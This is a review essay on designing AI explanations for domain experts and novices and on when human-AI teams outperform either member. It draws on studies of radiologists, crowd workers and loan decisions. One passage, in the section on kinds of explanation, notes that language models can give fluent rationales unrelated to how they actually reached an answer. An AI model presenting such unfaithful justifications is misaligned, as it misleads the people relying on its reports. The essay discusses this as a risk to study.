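# Designing AI Explanations for Domain Experts and Novices, and What Human Knowledge Adds to a Human-AI Team

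## What explanations are for and what counts as expertise

An AI explanation is information given with an AI system's output and meant to help a person understand or judge that output. The field, called explainable AI (XAI), goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s and revived once deep learning produced models that even specialists find hard to interpret. Engineers were the first audience because they had to find faults in their own models. Doctors, recruiters, loan officers and patients now receive explanations too, and they differ widely in what they know.

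Suppose an AI system reads a chest X-ray, highlights a patch at the top of the right lung and prints "tuberculosis, 78%". A radiologist and the patient look at the same screen. The radiologist can compare the patch with normal anatomy, and may see in the file that the patient had tuberculosis ten years ago, so the patch could be an old scar. The patient may remember the illness but does not know that a healed infection can leave a scar on the lung.

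Experts and novices also want different things from explanations. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about chest X-ray systems. The radiologists, who read about 31 such films a day, wanted to see where the system had found something and how strongly, and they complained about clutter and long text. They also warned that a tuberculosis label can mislead when the system lacks the patient's history. For *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, Karger (2026) held focus groups with 34 patients in Germany in 2022 and 2023. The patients felt unable to assess the AI's quality and wanted to know its accuracy and what kinds of data its developers had used. Most were highly educated and comfortable with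 technology, so other patients may find it even harder to assess the AI.

This patient can't use a colored patch to check anything, and two paragraphs on training data would only slow the radiologist down. They also differ in vocabulary. Participants in *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives* doubted that patients would understand labels taken from the health record, such as "hyperemesis" (severe vomiting).

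### From the case to the decision

The setting has five steps:

1. A case arrives, such as an X-ray or a loan application.
2. The person forms a judgment of their own.
3. The AI system produces an output: a label, a score or a ranking.
4. An explanation accompanies the output.
5. The person makes the final decision and answers for it.

Several of the Thai radiologists read the film, formed a preliminary diagnosis, consulted the AI and then went back to the film to look at any disagreement, roughly in that order. Many of them wanted to be able to switch the AI's marks on and off for this reason. If the marks are on the screen from the start, a radiologist may never form an independent judgment.

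Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A person who always follows it makes 10 errors, all from overreliance. If the person becomes more skeptical and overrules the AI in 20 cases picked at random, this corrects 2 of the AI's errors on average but rejects 18 correct answers, so the total rises from 10 errors to 26. General skepticism therefore does not help. The person needs to tell the wrong outputs from the right ones, which usually takes complementary knowledge, meaning information or skill that lets a person be right in cases where the AI is wrong.

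There is evidence that professionals rely too much on AI. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and found that 50% trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation methods tested. That figure alone does not show that the explanations caused the trust. A larger experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), summarized in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), comes closer to showing this. Among its more than 1,500 participants, those who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including incorrect ones.

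Most of the people Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed believed the opposite problem was more common, since physicians are cautious. Their opinions about colleagues are weak evidence here, because trust is an attitude and can differ from reliance, which is what a person does. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues on clinicians who report skepticism about AI advice but rely on it anyway.

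### Kinds of explanation

Most explanations in this field are local explanations, which account for one output. A global explanation describes how the model works in general, for instance by listing the criteria it applies to every job candidate. The table lists the main kinds of information a person may see beside a single output, using the X-ray as the example.

| Kind | What the person receives | Example |
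|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The parts of the input that contributed most to the output | A heatmap over the patch in the right lung |
| Similar examples | Earlier cases that resemble this one, with their outcomes | Three films with similar patches, two of them from patients with tuberculosis |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the result | "Without this patch, the output would be 'normal'." |
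| Confidence score | The model's stated probability that its output is correct | "Tuberculosis, 78%" |
| Written rationale | Reasons in ordinary language, often from a language model | "The shadow in the right upper lobe contains a cavity, which suggests tuberculosis." |

Feature attribution has a simple arithmetic form when the input is a table of facts. SHAP, a widely used tool, takes the difference between the model's prediction for a given case and its average prediction, and divides it among the features. Say a lender's model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10% and this applicant's at 25%. SHAP might assign +12 points to existing debt, +6 to late payments and −3 to long employment, which add up to the 15-point gap. These numbers describe the model's calculation, so they don't prove that debt causes default.

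On an image, the same idea produces a heatmap, which shows a location but not the reason it matters. Some of the Thai radiologists wanted more detail, such as whether the system had found a calcified nodule or a soft-tissue mass. Still, pointing to features is close to how radiologists already explain their conclusions. In the survey *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), 96% of participants said that they use important imaging features to explain their own diagnoses to colleagues. Similar cases played a smaller role, with 18 participants saying that such cases sometimes helped them decide and 15 saying that they did so in most cases. Counterfactuals ranked last among the forms of explanation offered, at 33%. That seems reasonable, because a radiologist cannot alter the film. Counterfactuals are more useful to someone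 who may be able to act on them, such as a rejected loan applicant who might be able to pay off a debt.

Confidence scores need explanation, even though they look simple. One AI expert in the Thai study pointed out that a high score does not guarantee that the heatmap is in the right place. Users can also misread the direction of the scale. In the medical experiment of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions with the help of an AI score from 0 to 100. A score of 0 meant that the image almost certainly contained a lesion and 100 meant that it almost certainly did not, so anyone who took a high score as a warning would have interpreted every score backwards.

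Written rationales are the most approachable kind of explanation, but they need the most care because they may not reflect how the system produced its answer. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example. Its robots chose each move by looking up the action with the highest learned value in a table. One robot also gave fluent reasons for its moves, but a separate text generator wrote them in the style of a person thinking aloud. The reasons could be plausible and even useful to a listener, but they played no part in the robot's choices.

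The robots don't show how often a language model's stated reasons differ from its real ones, because a language model writes both the answer and the rationale. It can still produce a convincing justification for an answer it reached on other grounds, and the reader cannot detect this from the wording. The reader can check whether the claims in the rationale are true, but this may take expertise. A radiologist can look for a cavity that the rationale mentions, while the patient has to trust that it is there.

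### Three kinds of expertise

In this literature, "expert" can refer to someone with any of three kinds of knowledge. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject of the decision, such as radiology, lending or birds. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI models work and fail, whatever the subject. Familiarity with a particular tool comes from using it and is largely knowledge of where it tends to go wrong. A novice has little domain expertise in the task at hand but may be skilled in another domain or know AI well.

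Medical knowledge, knowledge of how AI works, and experience with a particular tool can develop separately. All 11 radiologists in the Thai study had used chest X-ray AI daily for about four years, and they had learned that nipple shadows and electrocardiogram leads set off false alarms. They did not need to know how a neural network is built to learn this, and one of them said that doctors do not need to understand the algorithms in depth. A radiologist who moved to a hospital with a different system would keep their medical knowledge but be much less able to anticipate the tool's errors.

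Members of one profession can also differ a great deal in AI literacy. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) asked 410 human-resources managers in Germany to rate their own knowledge of AI. Based on these ratings, 91 had low AI literacy, 185 medium and 134 high. The true spread may differ from the self-ratings, but a designer who knows only that the users are HR professionals can predict little about how they will read a chart of feature weights.

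In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), the experts were data scientists, who scored higher than the novices on a test of AI literacy. Even so, they rated their familiarity with interpretability tools at only 4.3 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for their knowledge of machine learning. The task used passenger records from the Titanic, which require no special domain expertise, so the study's results about experts can't be assumed to apply to radiologists. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends that researchers report participants' domain, AI and data-analysis expertise separately, and finds that most don't report enough to make studies comparable.

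Ehsan and colleagues ran a study that comes close to testing whether people who know AI are harder to impress with a meaningless explanation. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet while robots crossed a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. One group was 96 undergraduates from an AI course who had already taken exams on the type of algorithm that controlled the robots. The other was 83 online workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups were similar in age and education.

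Participants watched three robots perform identical actions, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. One gave reasons for its actions in ordinary language. Another only announced its moves ("I will move right"). The third displayed unlabeled numbers, its learned estimates of how much future reward each action would bring. Participants then ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, their confidence in the robot, and their willingness to give it another chance. They also wrote down the reasons for their rankings.

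Participants preferred the robot that gave reasons overall, but the two groups differed on the other two robots. The AI students found the numerical robot (NR) harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. Many took the numbers as a sign that an algorithm was at work, or expected to be able to use them for debugging, though only a small minority guessed what they meant. The participants without an AI background preferred the announcing robot on every measure except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. Some of them were impressed by the numerical robot because they couldn't understand it. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

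All three robots used the same decision mechanism and made the same moves, so there was no good reason to see one as more intelligent than another. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons, and that the AI students were more inclined to over-trust them. The students' training may have contributed by teaching them to associate numbers with sound methods.

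The experiment measured impressions, with no decisions at stake, so it does not show that AI-literate users make worse decisions. Students partway through a degree are also not working engineers, and the researchers could not randomly assign people to an AI background, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the results. The findings are still a good reason not to treat AI literacy as protection against a bad explanation, and to say plainly what any number on the screen measures.

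### Four aims

People ask explanations to serve at least four purposes, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another.

The simplest aim to state is accuracy, which means that final decisions should be right more often. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* tested this with radiologists who judged 50 X-rays, and found that explainable AI improved their performance. Explanations can also help lay people. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) had 4,302 online participants classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal with no AI, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. They found that explanations improved performance.

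Warranted trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is, so a good explanation will sometimes make a user trust an output less. Radiologists in the 2026 survey of expectations most often said they wanted explanations so that they could have confidence and trust in using the model, but an explanation can make users more confident without giving them good reason to be. In Kalff and Simbeck's study, managers rated a recruiting dashboard for qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness, then answered five factual questions about it. Adding counterfactuals raised the average rating from 2.81 to 3.10, but among managers with low AI literacy it lowered the average number of correct answers from 2.93 to 2.36.

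Learning means that the person does better later, perhaps without the AI, or comes to know where the tool fails. Comprehension is easy to mistake for learning. Naqvi and colleagues gave their data scientists ten questions after a session with SHAP, and the novices scored higher than the experts, 80.9% to 74.2%. The researchers' explanation was that novices studied the plots thoroughly while experts skimmed them for what they needed. With 23 participants and wide variation within each group, the gap could easily be chance. The participants could also consult the plots while they answered, so their scores are weak evidence of what they would remember a month later.

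Accountability requires that someone can reconstruct a decision and answer for it. About half of the patients in Karger's study did not mind an opaque model as long as it performed demonstrably better, while the rest wanted people to be able to reconstruct how it reached a result, so that they could clear up a misdiagnosis and assign responsibility. Patients in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* also asked who stands behind such systems and who is responsible for the data.

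A single explanation can serve one of these aims and fail another. A rationale that had no part in producing the system's answer may still improve accuracy if it directs a radiologist to a real cavity, but it is false as a record of why the system gave that answer. The system also cannot explain the human's part in the decision. In the survey *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, 90.5% of patients said that a physician who disagrees with the AI should explain why, and those reasons have to come from the physician.

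## Why human-AI teams often do no better than the AI alone

A loan officer can become more accurate with an AI's help and still be less accurate than the AI alone. A human-AI team achieves complementary team performance only when it is more accurate than both the human alone and the AI alone. If it doesn't, and accuracy is all that matters, the lender could do at least as well by relying on just the officer or just the AI.

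Confidence scores can help people decide when to trust an AI, because a good score is lowest where the AI is most likely to be wrong. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing these scores helped participants choose when to follow the AI but did not make their decisions more accurate.

### The income experiment

The researchers recruited 72 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants saw profiles of people from the 1994 US census and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, education, occupation and marital status. It also showed, for each attribute, how many people in ten with the same value earned more than $50,000. For example, the number was 5 for executives and managers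 and 2 for people who worked 40 hours a week. Participants still had to work out how to combine the eight numbers into one prediction.

The AI was a model made of decision trees, a standard tool for tabular data and far simpler than the language models of 2026. It was trained on 70% of the same census records.

After 20 practice profiles, participants worked through 40 more. For each one they made their own prediction, received some information from the AI, settled on a final answer and then learned who had been right. A correct final answer earned five cents and a wrong one cost two. The researchers varied three things, which gave eight conditions (2×2×2) with nine participants in each:

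- Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, worded as the number of times out of ten that its prediction is correct for similar people.
- Half saw the AI's prediction. The others had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without knowing its answer.
- Half worked with a model that used all eight attributes. The others worked with a model that lacked marital status, which they could see themselves and which the screen marked as extra information for them.

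The researchers drew eight profiles from each of five confidence bands between 50% and 100% to include enough cases in which the AI was unsure. On this harder mix, the AI was right 75% of the time, while the participants' own predictions were right about 65% of the time.

Confidence scores helped participants adjust how much they relied on the AI. Participants who saw the scores followed the AI much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and slightly less often when it was below 60%. Those who did not see them followed the AI about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern held even among participants who had to hand over cases without seeing the AI's prediction.

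However, neither the confidence scores nor the AI's predictions significantly changed the accuracy of the final decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) later compared such studies and put the accuracy of Zhang's teams at 73%, two percentage points below the AI alone.

### Cases that are hard for both

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people found the same cases hard as the model did. When the AI was confident, participants mostly agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few answers. When the AI was unsure, participants had good reason to doubt it, but their own predictions were no better.

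Some arithmetic shows how tight this constraint is. Take 40 yes-or-no cases in which the AI has low confidence, and suppose that it gets 24 right and the person gets 22 right:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 14 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 8 |

The person and the AI disagree on 18 cases, of which the AI is right on 10 and the person on 8. The team gets 22 cases right if the person keeps their own answer in all 18, and 24 if they accept the AI's. The difference between these totals always equals the difference between their separate scores, so whichever is more accurate overall is also right more often when they disagree.

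Zhang's participants were less accurate than the AI in every confidence band, although the gap was smaller in the low bands. An average participant with only the confidence score to go by would therefore have done best to follow the AI every time, even at 55% confidence, and so match its 75% accuracy. To do better, the participant would have had to pick out the 8 cases from among the 18, which takes complementary knowledge. Being right by luck isn't enough, because someone who flips a coin on yes-or-no questions will be right on about half of the AI's errors without knowing which ones.

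Zhang and colleagues offer the overlap between people's errors and the model's as a potential reason, but their evidence is indirect. They show that people and the model both got worse as the model's confidence fell. They don't report how often each participant was right when the model was wrong. The overlap is still plausible, partly because the experiment nearly guaranteed it. The numbers beside the attributes came from the model's training data, so most of what participants knew about the task was a simplified version of what the model had already learned.

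### An extra fact that added little

The condition with the missing attribute looks like a test of information asymmetry, where one member of the team has facts about the case that the other lacks. Participants could see marital status and knew that the model did not have it. This did not significantly change how often they followed the AI, and it did not raise their overall decision accuracy.

Private information may still help a team, but in this experiment it added little. Marital status was the most important attribute in the researchers' ranking, yet a model that had it was right 84% of the time on a fresh sample, compared with 83% for a model without it. The other attributes presumably carry much of the same information, since age, for instance, gives some indication of whether a person is married. The participants' advantage would therefore give a model trained to use it about one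 more correct answer in a hundred, and it probably helped people who didn't know how to use it less. Zhang and colleagues point out that participants acted rationally when they trusted both models equally.

A fact helps the team if it changes the answer in cases that the AI gets wrong. The X-ray patient's old tuberculosis does this, but marital status mostly didn't. A designer can't distinguish these two situations by asking users only whether they know things the AI doesn't, because users will say yes in both.

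### How much weight the experiment can bear

The participants were crowd workers with no experience of predicting incomes and nothing at stake beyond a small bonus, and there were only nine per condition. The finding about confidence is more reliable than such small groups would usually allow, because the researchers could pool conditions and compare 36 people who saw scores with 36 who did not, over 40 decisions each. The finding about accuracy is weaker. An experiment of this size could easily miss a gain of two or three points, so it does not rule out a small effect of confidence scores on accuracy.

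Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment with only nine new participants, who saw a bar chart of each attribute's SHAP contribution, positive or negative. Whether the AI was confident or not, they followed it about as often as people who had seen only its prediction, and their final accuracy was no higher. They could in principle have inferred the AI's confidence from the chart, because bars that nearly cancel out mean an uncertain prediction. The researchers suspect that participants just checked whether the top reason looked sensible. It often did, because being married appeared as the main reason for a high income even when the AI was close to guessing. This is a reason to be careful with such charts, but comparing three groups of nine people can't show that explanations don't work.

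A larger variation on the experiment supports the overlap explanation. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) gave 112 crowd workers a similar task, with the threshold raised to $100,000 to allow for inflation. They selected profiles so that human and model confidence would often differ. In a quarter of the cases people tended to be sure and the model was not, in another quarter the reverse was true, and in the rest both were sure or both unsure. The model was again right in 75% of cases.

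Participants who saw the model's prediction and its confidence were significantly more accurate than the model alone, and more accurate than they were without help. Their accuracy improved mainly when they were unsure and the model was confident. When they were sure and the model was not, their accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that they mostly kept their own answers.

Of the four kinds of help that Papantonis and Belle tested, only showing the model's confidence scores alone produced a team that significantly beat both members. Another group also received the model's error rates and SHAP explanations. They understood the model far better, and 64.3% of them could identify the attribute that mattered most in a given case, while nobody in the other groups could. Their final decisions were still not significantly more accurate than their first ones, but they had less room to improve because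 they started out more accurate than the group that saw only confidence. The researchers chose the profiles on purpose, so the result shows that confidence scores can help when people and the model struggle with different cases, but not how often that happens in practice.

### Three tasks with evenly matched partners

Many earlier studies reported that explanations made human-AI teams more accurate. Bansal and colleagues objected that the AI in these studies was usually far better than the people, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their scores. Lai and Tan (2019), for example, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87% and the team 75%. The explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and accuracy rose because the answer was usually correct.

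Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so that both could contribute. In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. One task used 50 beer reviews and the other used 50 Amazon book reviews. In the third task, people answered 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, which got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. About 100 crowd workers took part in each condition. They earned a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which gave them a reason not to simply copy the AI.

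The teams did better than either the person or the AI alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score. Adding explanations did not significantly improve results further on any task. For example, participants who also saw highlights of the words behind the AI's answer were right about beer reviews 88% of the time.

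Human and AI errors overlapped differently across the tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, the AI was right on many cases that people often missed, and it got some cases wrong that most people found easy, so each could correct the other. The book reviews included few cases that people struggled with but the AI got right, so the AI could add little. Its help raised people's accuracy by about 20% in relative terms on the logic questions but by only about 2% on the book reviews. Participants seem to have noticed this difference. In a sample of their comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered logic questions.

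The reason for the small gain on book reviews is not entirely clear. Bansal and colleagues write in one passage that the AI's errors there correlated strongly with people's errors, and in another that most people were right on most of the cases the AI got wrong. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the second would mean that people had plenty to add. The safer reading is that the AI could rarely correct people's mistakes on this task, however often people could correct the AI's.

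On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong, than people who saw only its confidence score. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so both groups should have been about equally good at the task. Some people who saw explanations therefore probably got questions wrong that they would have got right with the confidence score alone.

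The effect was the opposite for book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% over showing the confidence score when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that these errors may have been obvious enough to teach people to be careful. So explanations don't always make people more gullible, and their effect may depend on how easily people can recognize the AI's mistakes for themselves.

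Bansal and colleagues also tried to make people more skeptical when the AI was uncertain. Their "adaptive" explanations supported only the AI's top answer when it was confident, and also supported its second choice when it was not. People agreed with the AI less often in the uncertain cases, but the team did not become significantly more accurate. A person who rightly doubts the AI still has to find the correct answer, which had also been a difficulty for Zhang's participants. Replacing the AI's highlights with ones a human had selected didn't significantly improve accuracy either, although more people called those explanations useful.

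Bansal's participants saw the AI's recommendation from the start, so they had less chance to think independently than Zhang's, who had to commit to a prediction before seeing anything from the AI. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that this could have anchored people to the AI's answer, so some of the harm may have come from when the recommendation appeared as well as from the explanations. They also caution that their results may not apply to experts in fields such as medicine, because all three tasks relied on common sense.

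### What a hundred experiments add up to

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, screened 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept those that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. This left 106 experiments with 370 results. To compare results on different scales, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

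Teams did much better than the human alone (g = 0.64) but slightly worse than whichever member was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The gain over the human alone may be somewhat overestimated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favor studies in which AI helps people. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better member.

The average combines very different outcomes, which differed most by whether the human or the AI was better alone. Teams tended to outperform both members when the human was better (g = 0.46), but they tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54), as it was in 249 of the 370 results.

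The divide is especially clear in Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), a paper in the analysis that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks. The team did worse than the AI alone on fake hotel reviews, but better than either the human or the AI alone on photographs of birds. The table lists these two results with three from the experiments above, ordered by how far the AI was ahead.

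| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Team compared with its better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 51% | 87% | 75% | −12 points |
| Fake hotel reviews (Cabrera and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Income from census records | 65% | 75% | 73% | −2 points |
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | +5 points |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points |

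Five results are too few to prove much, but they follow the pattern of the larger set. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. It probably also matters that a human made the final decision in more than 95% of the AI systems they examined. When a person is less accurate than the AI, the AI is right more often in cases where they disagree, so the person lowers the team's accuracy by keeping their own answer without a special reason. A more accurate person can safely keep their own answer by default and use the AI's when they are unsure.

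Explanations made no significant difference. The average effect was −0.25 when people saw an explanation and −0.21 when they didn't. The average was somewhat better with confidence scores (−0.12) than without them (−0.29), but this difference was not significant either. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on the type of task and how people and AI divide it.

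That claim somewhat overstates the evidence. The comparison is across experiments with different tasks and users, and it groups all explanations together. An average near zero could also hide effects in opposite directions, like those Bansal and colleagues found for right and wrong advice. The result is a strong reason not to expect explanations to improve a team's performance by default, but it is only weak evidence that no explanation can.

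Some results were better than the overall average suggests. In 44% of the results that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the team beat both the human alone and the AI alone. Teams also did better in later papers. The average was −0.56 for papers published in 2020 and −0.47 for 2021, but close to zero for 2022 and slightly positive for 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of progress, perhaps because researchers had begun to design for complementarity. The average was also positive (0.19) for tasks in which people produced something open-ended, such as a text, but it came from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

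None of these experiments involved the AI systems of 2026, and in 65 of the 370 results the researchers simulated the AI. If newer systems outperform people on more tasks, more teams will fall short of the AI alone, unless people can contribute something the AI lacks. This is an extrapolation, and it could be wrong because a stronger AI could also make different errors or give better explanations.

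In a more recent overview, *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) likewise write that teams which outperform their best member remain rare. Their preprint reports no new experiments and draws on Vaccaro's meta-analysis, so it adds little independent support. They mainly argue that researchers have concentrated too much on interpretability, trust and interfaces. They want designers to consider the whole setting of a decision, including how far the information available to the human and the machine overlaps, and how hard it is for either to get more.

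They also object to judging teams by accuracy alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues partly agree. An AI may be more accurate on average but still occasionally make a disastrous error. A hospital could reasonably accept a few more minor mistakes from a human-AI team if the human prevents the disasters. Where the law requires a human to decide, the team's improvement over the unaided human may be the more relevant measure.

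### Nothing to add, or knowledge that goes unused

A human-AI team can fail to beat the AI alone because the human has nothing to add, or because the human doesn't use knowledge that would help. The team's final accuracy can be the same in both cases.

Suppose two loan officers each judge the same 100 applications with help from an AI that gets 20 of them wrong. Without the AI, the first officer would get 10 of those 20 right, no better than guessing. The second would get 16 right, because she knows local employers whose troubles don't yet show in the data. But when she sees the AI's recommendations, she gives up most of these correct answers, and each officer corrects only four of the AI's errors. If each also wrongly overrules the AI four times, both teams make 80 correct decisions, the same number as the AI alone.

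Zhang's participants were probably closer to the first officer, since nearly everything they knew came from the model's data. Bansal's participants who followed well-explained but wrong advice on beer reviews were closer to the second officer. Many real teams probably have both problems, with users who know more than the AI about some cases and less about most.

A clearer explanation won't help the first officer much, because she has no knowledge to check it against. She needs new information about the applicants or a different part of the work. The second officer already has the knowledge, so a better explanation or a chance to record her own judgment before seeing the AI's might be enough. To tell the two officers apart, the lender has to know what each would have decided without the AI, particularly in the cases the AI gets wrong.

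## Measuring what the user could add before designing the interface

A lender can find out what its loan officers would add by having them judge old applications without the AI. It could run the AI on 1,000 past loans with known outcomes, then have an officer decide each case from the file she would normally see, including any notes the AI can't read. Every loan falls into one of four groups: both were right, only the AI was right, only the officer was right, or both were wrong.

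The officer must not see the AI's output or know how the loan turned out. The developers must not have trained the AI on the same loans, or it will look more accurate than it is. The sample also has to contain enough AI errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, 1,000 loans include only about 100 that the officer could correct. The lender could add more cases that the AI got wrong, but it would have to weight the results to reflect how common such cases really are. Weighting can't make up for the missing data on refused applicants. The lender never learns whether they would have repaid, so the measurement covers only people who got a loan.

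### Complementarity potential and effect

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of comparison into a set of measures in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*. For each case, *h* is the human's error, *a* is the AI's and *t* is the team's. On a yes-or-no question, the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. On an estimate, such as a house price, the error is the distance from the true value. *H*, *A* and *T* are the averages of *h*, *a* and *t* over all cases.

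| Measure | Formula if the AI is better overall | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity potential | *A* | The most by which the team could improve on the AI |
| Inherent potential | Average of max(0, *a* − *h*) | The part available by using the human's answer wherever it is better |
| Collaborative potential | Average of min(*h*, *a*) | The rest, which takes a better answer than either gave alone |
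| Complementarity effect | *A* − *T* | The improvement that the team achieves |

If the human is better overall, the human's and the AI's errors swap places in the formulas. The inherent and collaborative parts always add up to the total potential.

Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 cases. The AI is wrong on 13, the human is wrong on 15, and both are wrong on 5:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
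|---|---|---|
| Human right | 2 | 8 |
| Human wrong | 10 | 5 |

The AI makes fewer errors than the human, so the team's potential for improvement is the AI's 13 errors. Eight of these are inherent potential, because the human had the right answer. The other five, which both got wrong, are collaborative potential.

The team then gets 9 cases wrong, for an effect of 13 − 9 = 4, or 31% of the potential. It corrects three of the eight errors that the human could have fixed alone, which is an inherent effect of 3. It also solves three of the five cases that both members got wrong on their own, but gets two cases wrong that the AI alone would have got right, which leaves a collaborative effect of 1. An evaluator should report these corrections and new errors separately, because a collaborative effect near zero could mean that the team changed nothing or that it introduced about as many errors as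 it corrected.

This team is more accurate than either of its members but still gets 36% of the cases wrong. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object to complementarity as a standard partly because two poor decision-makers can achieve it by performing slightly less badly together than alone. They also point out that an overall gain can hide losses for some groups, so a lender should repeat the calculation for each type of applicant.

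When the task is to estimate a number, the same case can contribute to both inherent and collaborative potential. Suppose a house is worth $700,000, the AI estimates $600,000 and the human estimates $740,000. Using the human's answer would cut the error from $100,000 to $40,000, so the inherent potential is $60,000 and the collaborative potential is the remaining $40,000. The average of the two estimates, $670,000, would be closer than either because one was too low and the other too high.

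The inherent part of the potential is more informative about the user than the total, because it depends on what this particular person got right. When the AI is the better member of the team, the total equals the AI's error, whoever its partner is. The total also assumes that perfect decisions are possible, but no loan officer can foresee every illness or layoff that leads to a default.

### A photograph and a different set of errors

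Hemmer and colleagues trace the differences between human and AI errors to two sources. One is information asymmetry, like the lender's unread notes. The other is capability asymmetry, where the human and the AI have the same facts but process them differently, and so make mistakes on different cases. They tested each source in an online experiment in which participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one.

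In the first experiment, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. The AI was a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. It used each house's street, city, size and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. About half of the participants also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI did not have.

In the second, 144 people sorted 15 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as airplane, dog and car. About half worked with an image-recognition network trained in the usual way. The others worked with a "complementary" version, also trained on people's answers so that it would do better on pictures people find hard.

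| | Houses, no photograph | Houses, photograph | Pictures, standard AI | Pictures, complementary AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Average error, AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Average error, person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 | 24.7% | 14.6% |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 | 6.4 points | 24.8 points |
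| Share of inherent potential used | 34% | 45% | 58% | 89% |
| Complementarity effect | $2,985 | $15,071 | 1.9 points | 12.1 points |

The photograph improved people's own estimates by about $51,000 and the team's by about $12,000. Only the teams with a photograph were significantly more accurate than the AI alone. People evidently learned more from the photograph than from marital status in the income experiment, where the model could largely predict income without the missing fact. Participants with the photograph also used a larger share of the inherent potential. They did not dismiss the AI's advice, although Hemmer and colleagues had thought that people with private information might.

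Each AI was wrong on 4 of the 15 pictures. Without help, the average participant correctly answered about one of the four that the standard AI got wrong, and 3.7 of the four that the complementary AI got wrong. When participants saw the AI's answers, they corrected about 0.6 of the standard AI's errors and 3.3 of the complementary AI's. Those with the complementary AI also lost about 1.5 pictures each, on balance, by departing from its correct answers. People who see an AI fail on easy pictures have some reason to doubt it on hard ones, but this AI was usually right on the hard ones.

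The complementary AI was wrong on 34% of the full set of test pictures, compared with 27% for the standard one. The researchers then picked 15 pictures on which the two AIs made the same number of errors, though not on the same pictures. The experiment therefore shows that people can work well with an AI whose mistakes they can recognize, but not that a developer should accept a less accurate model to get this benefit.

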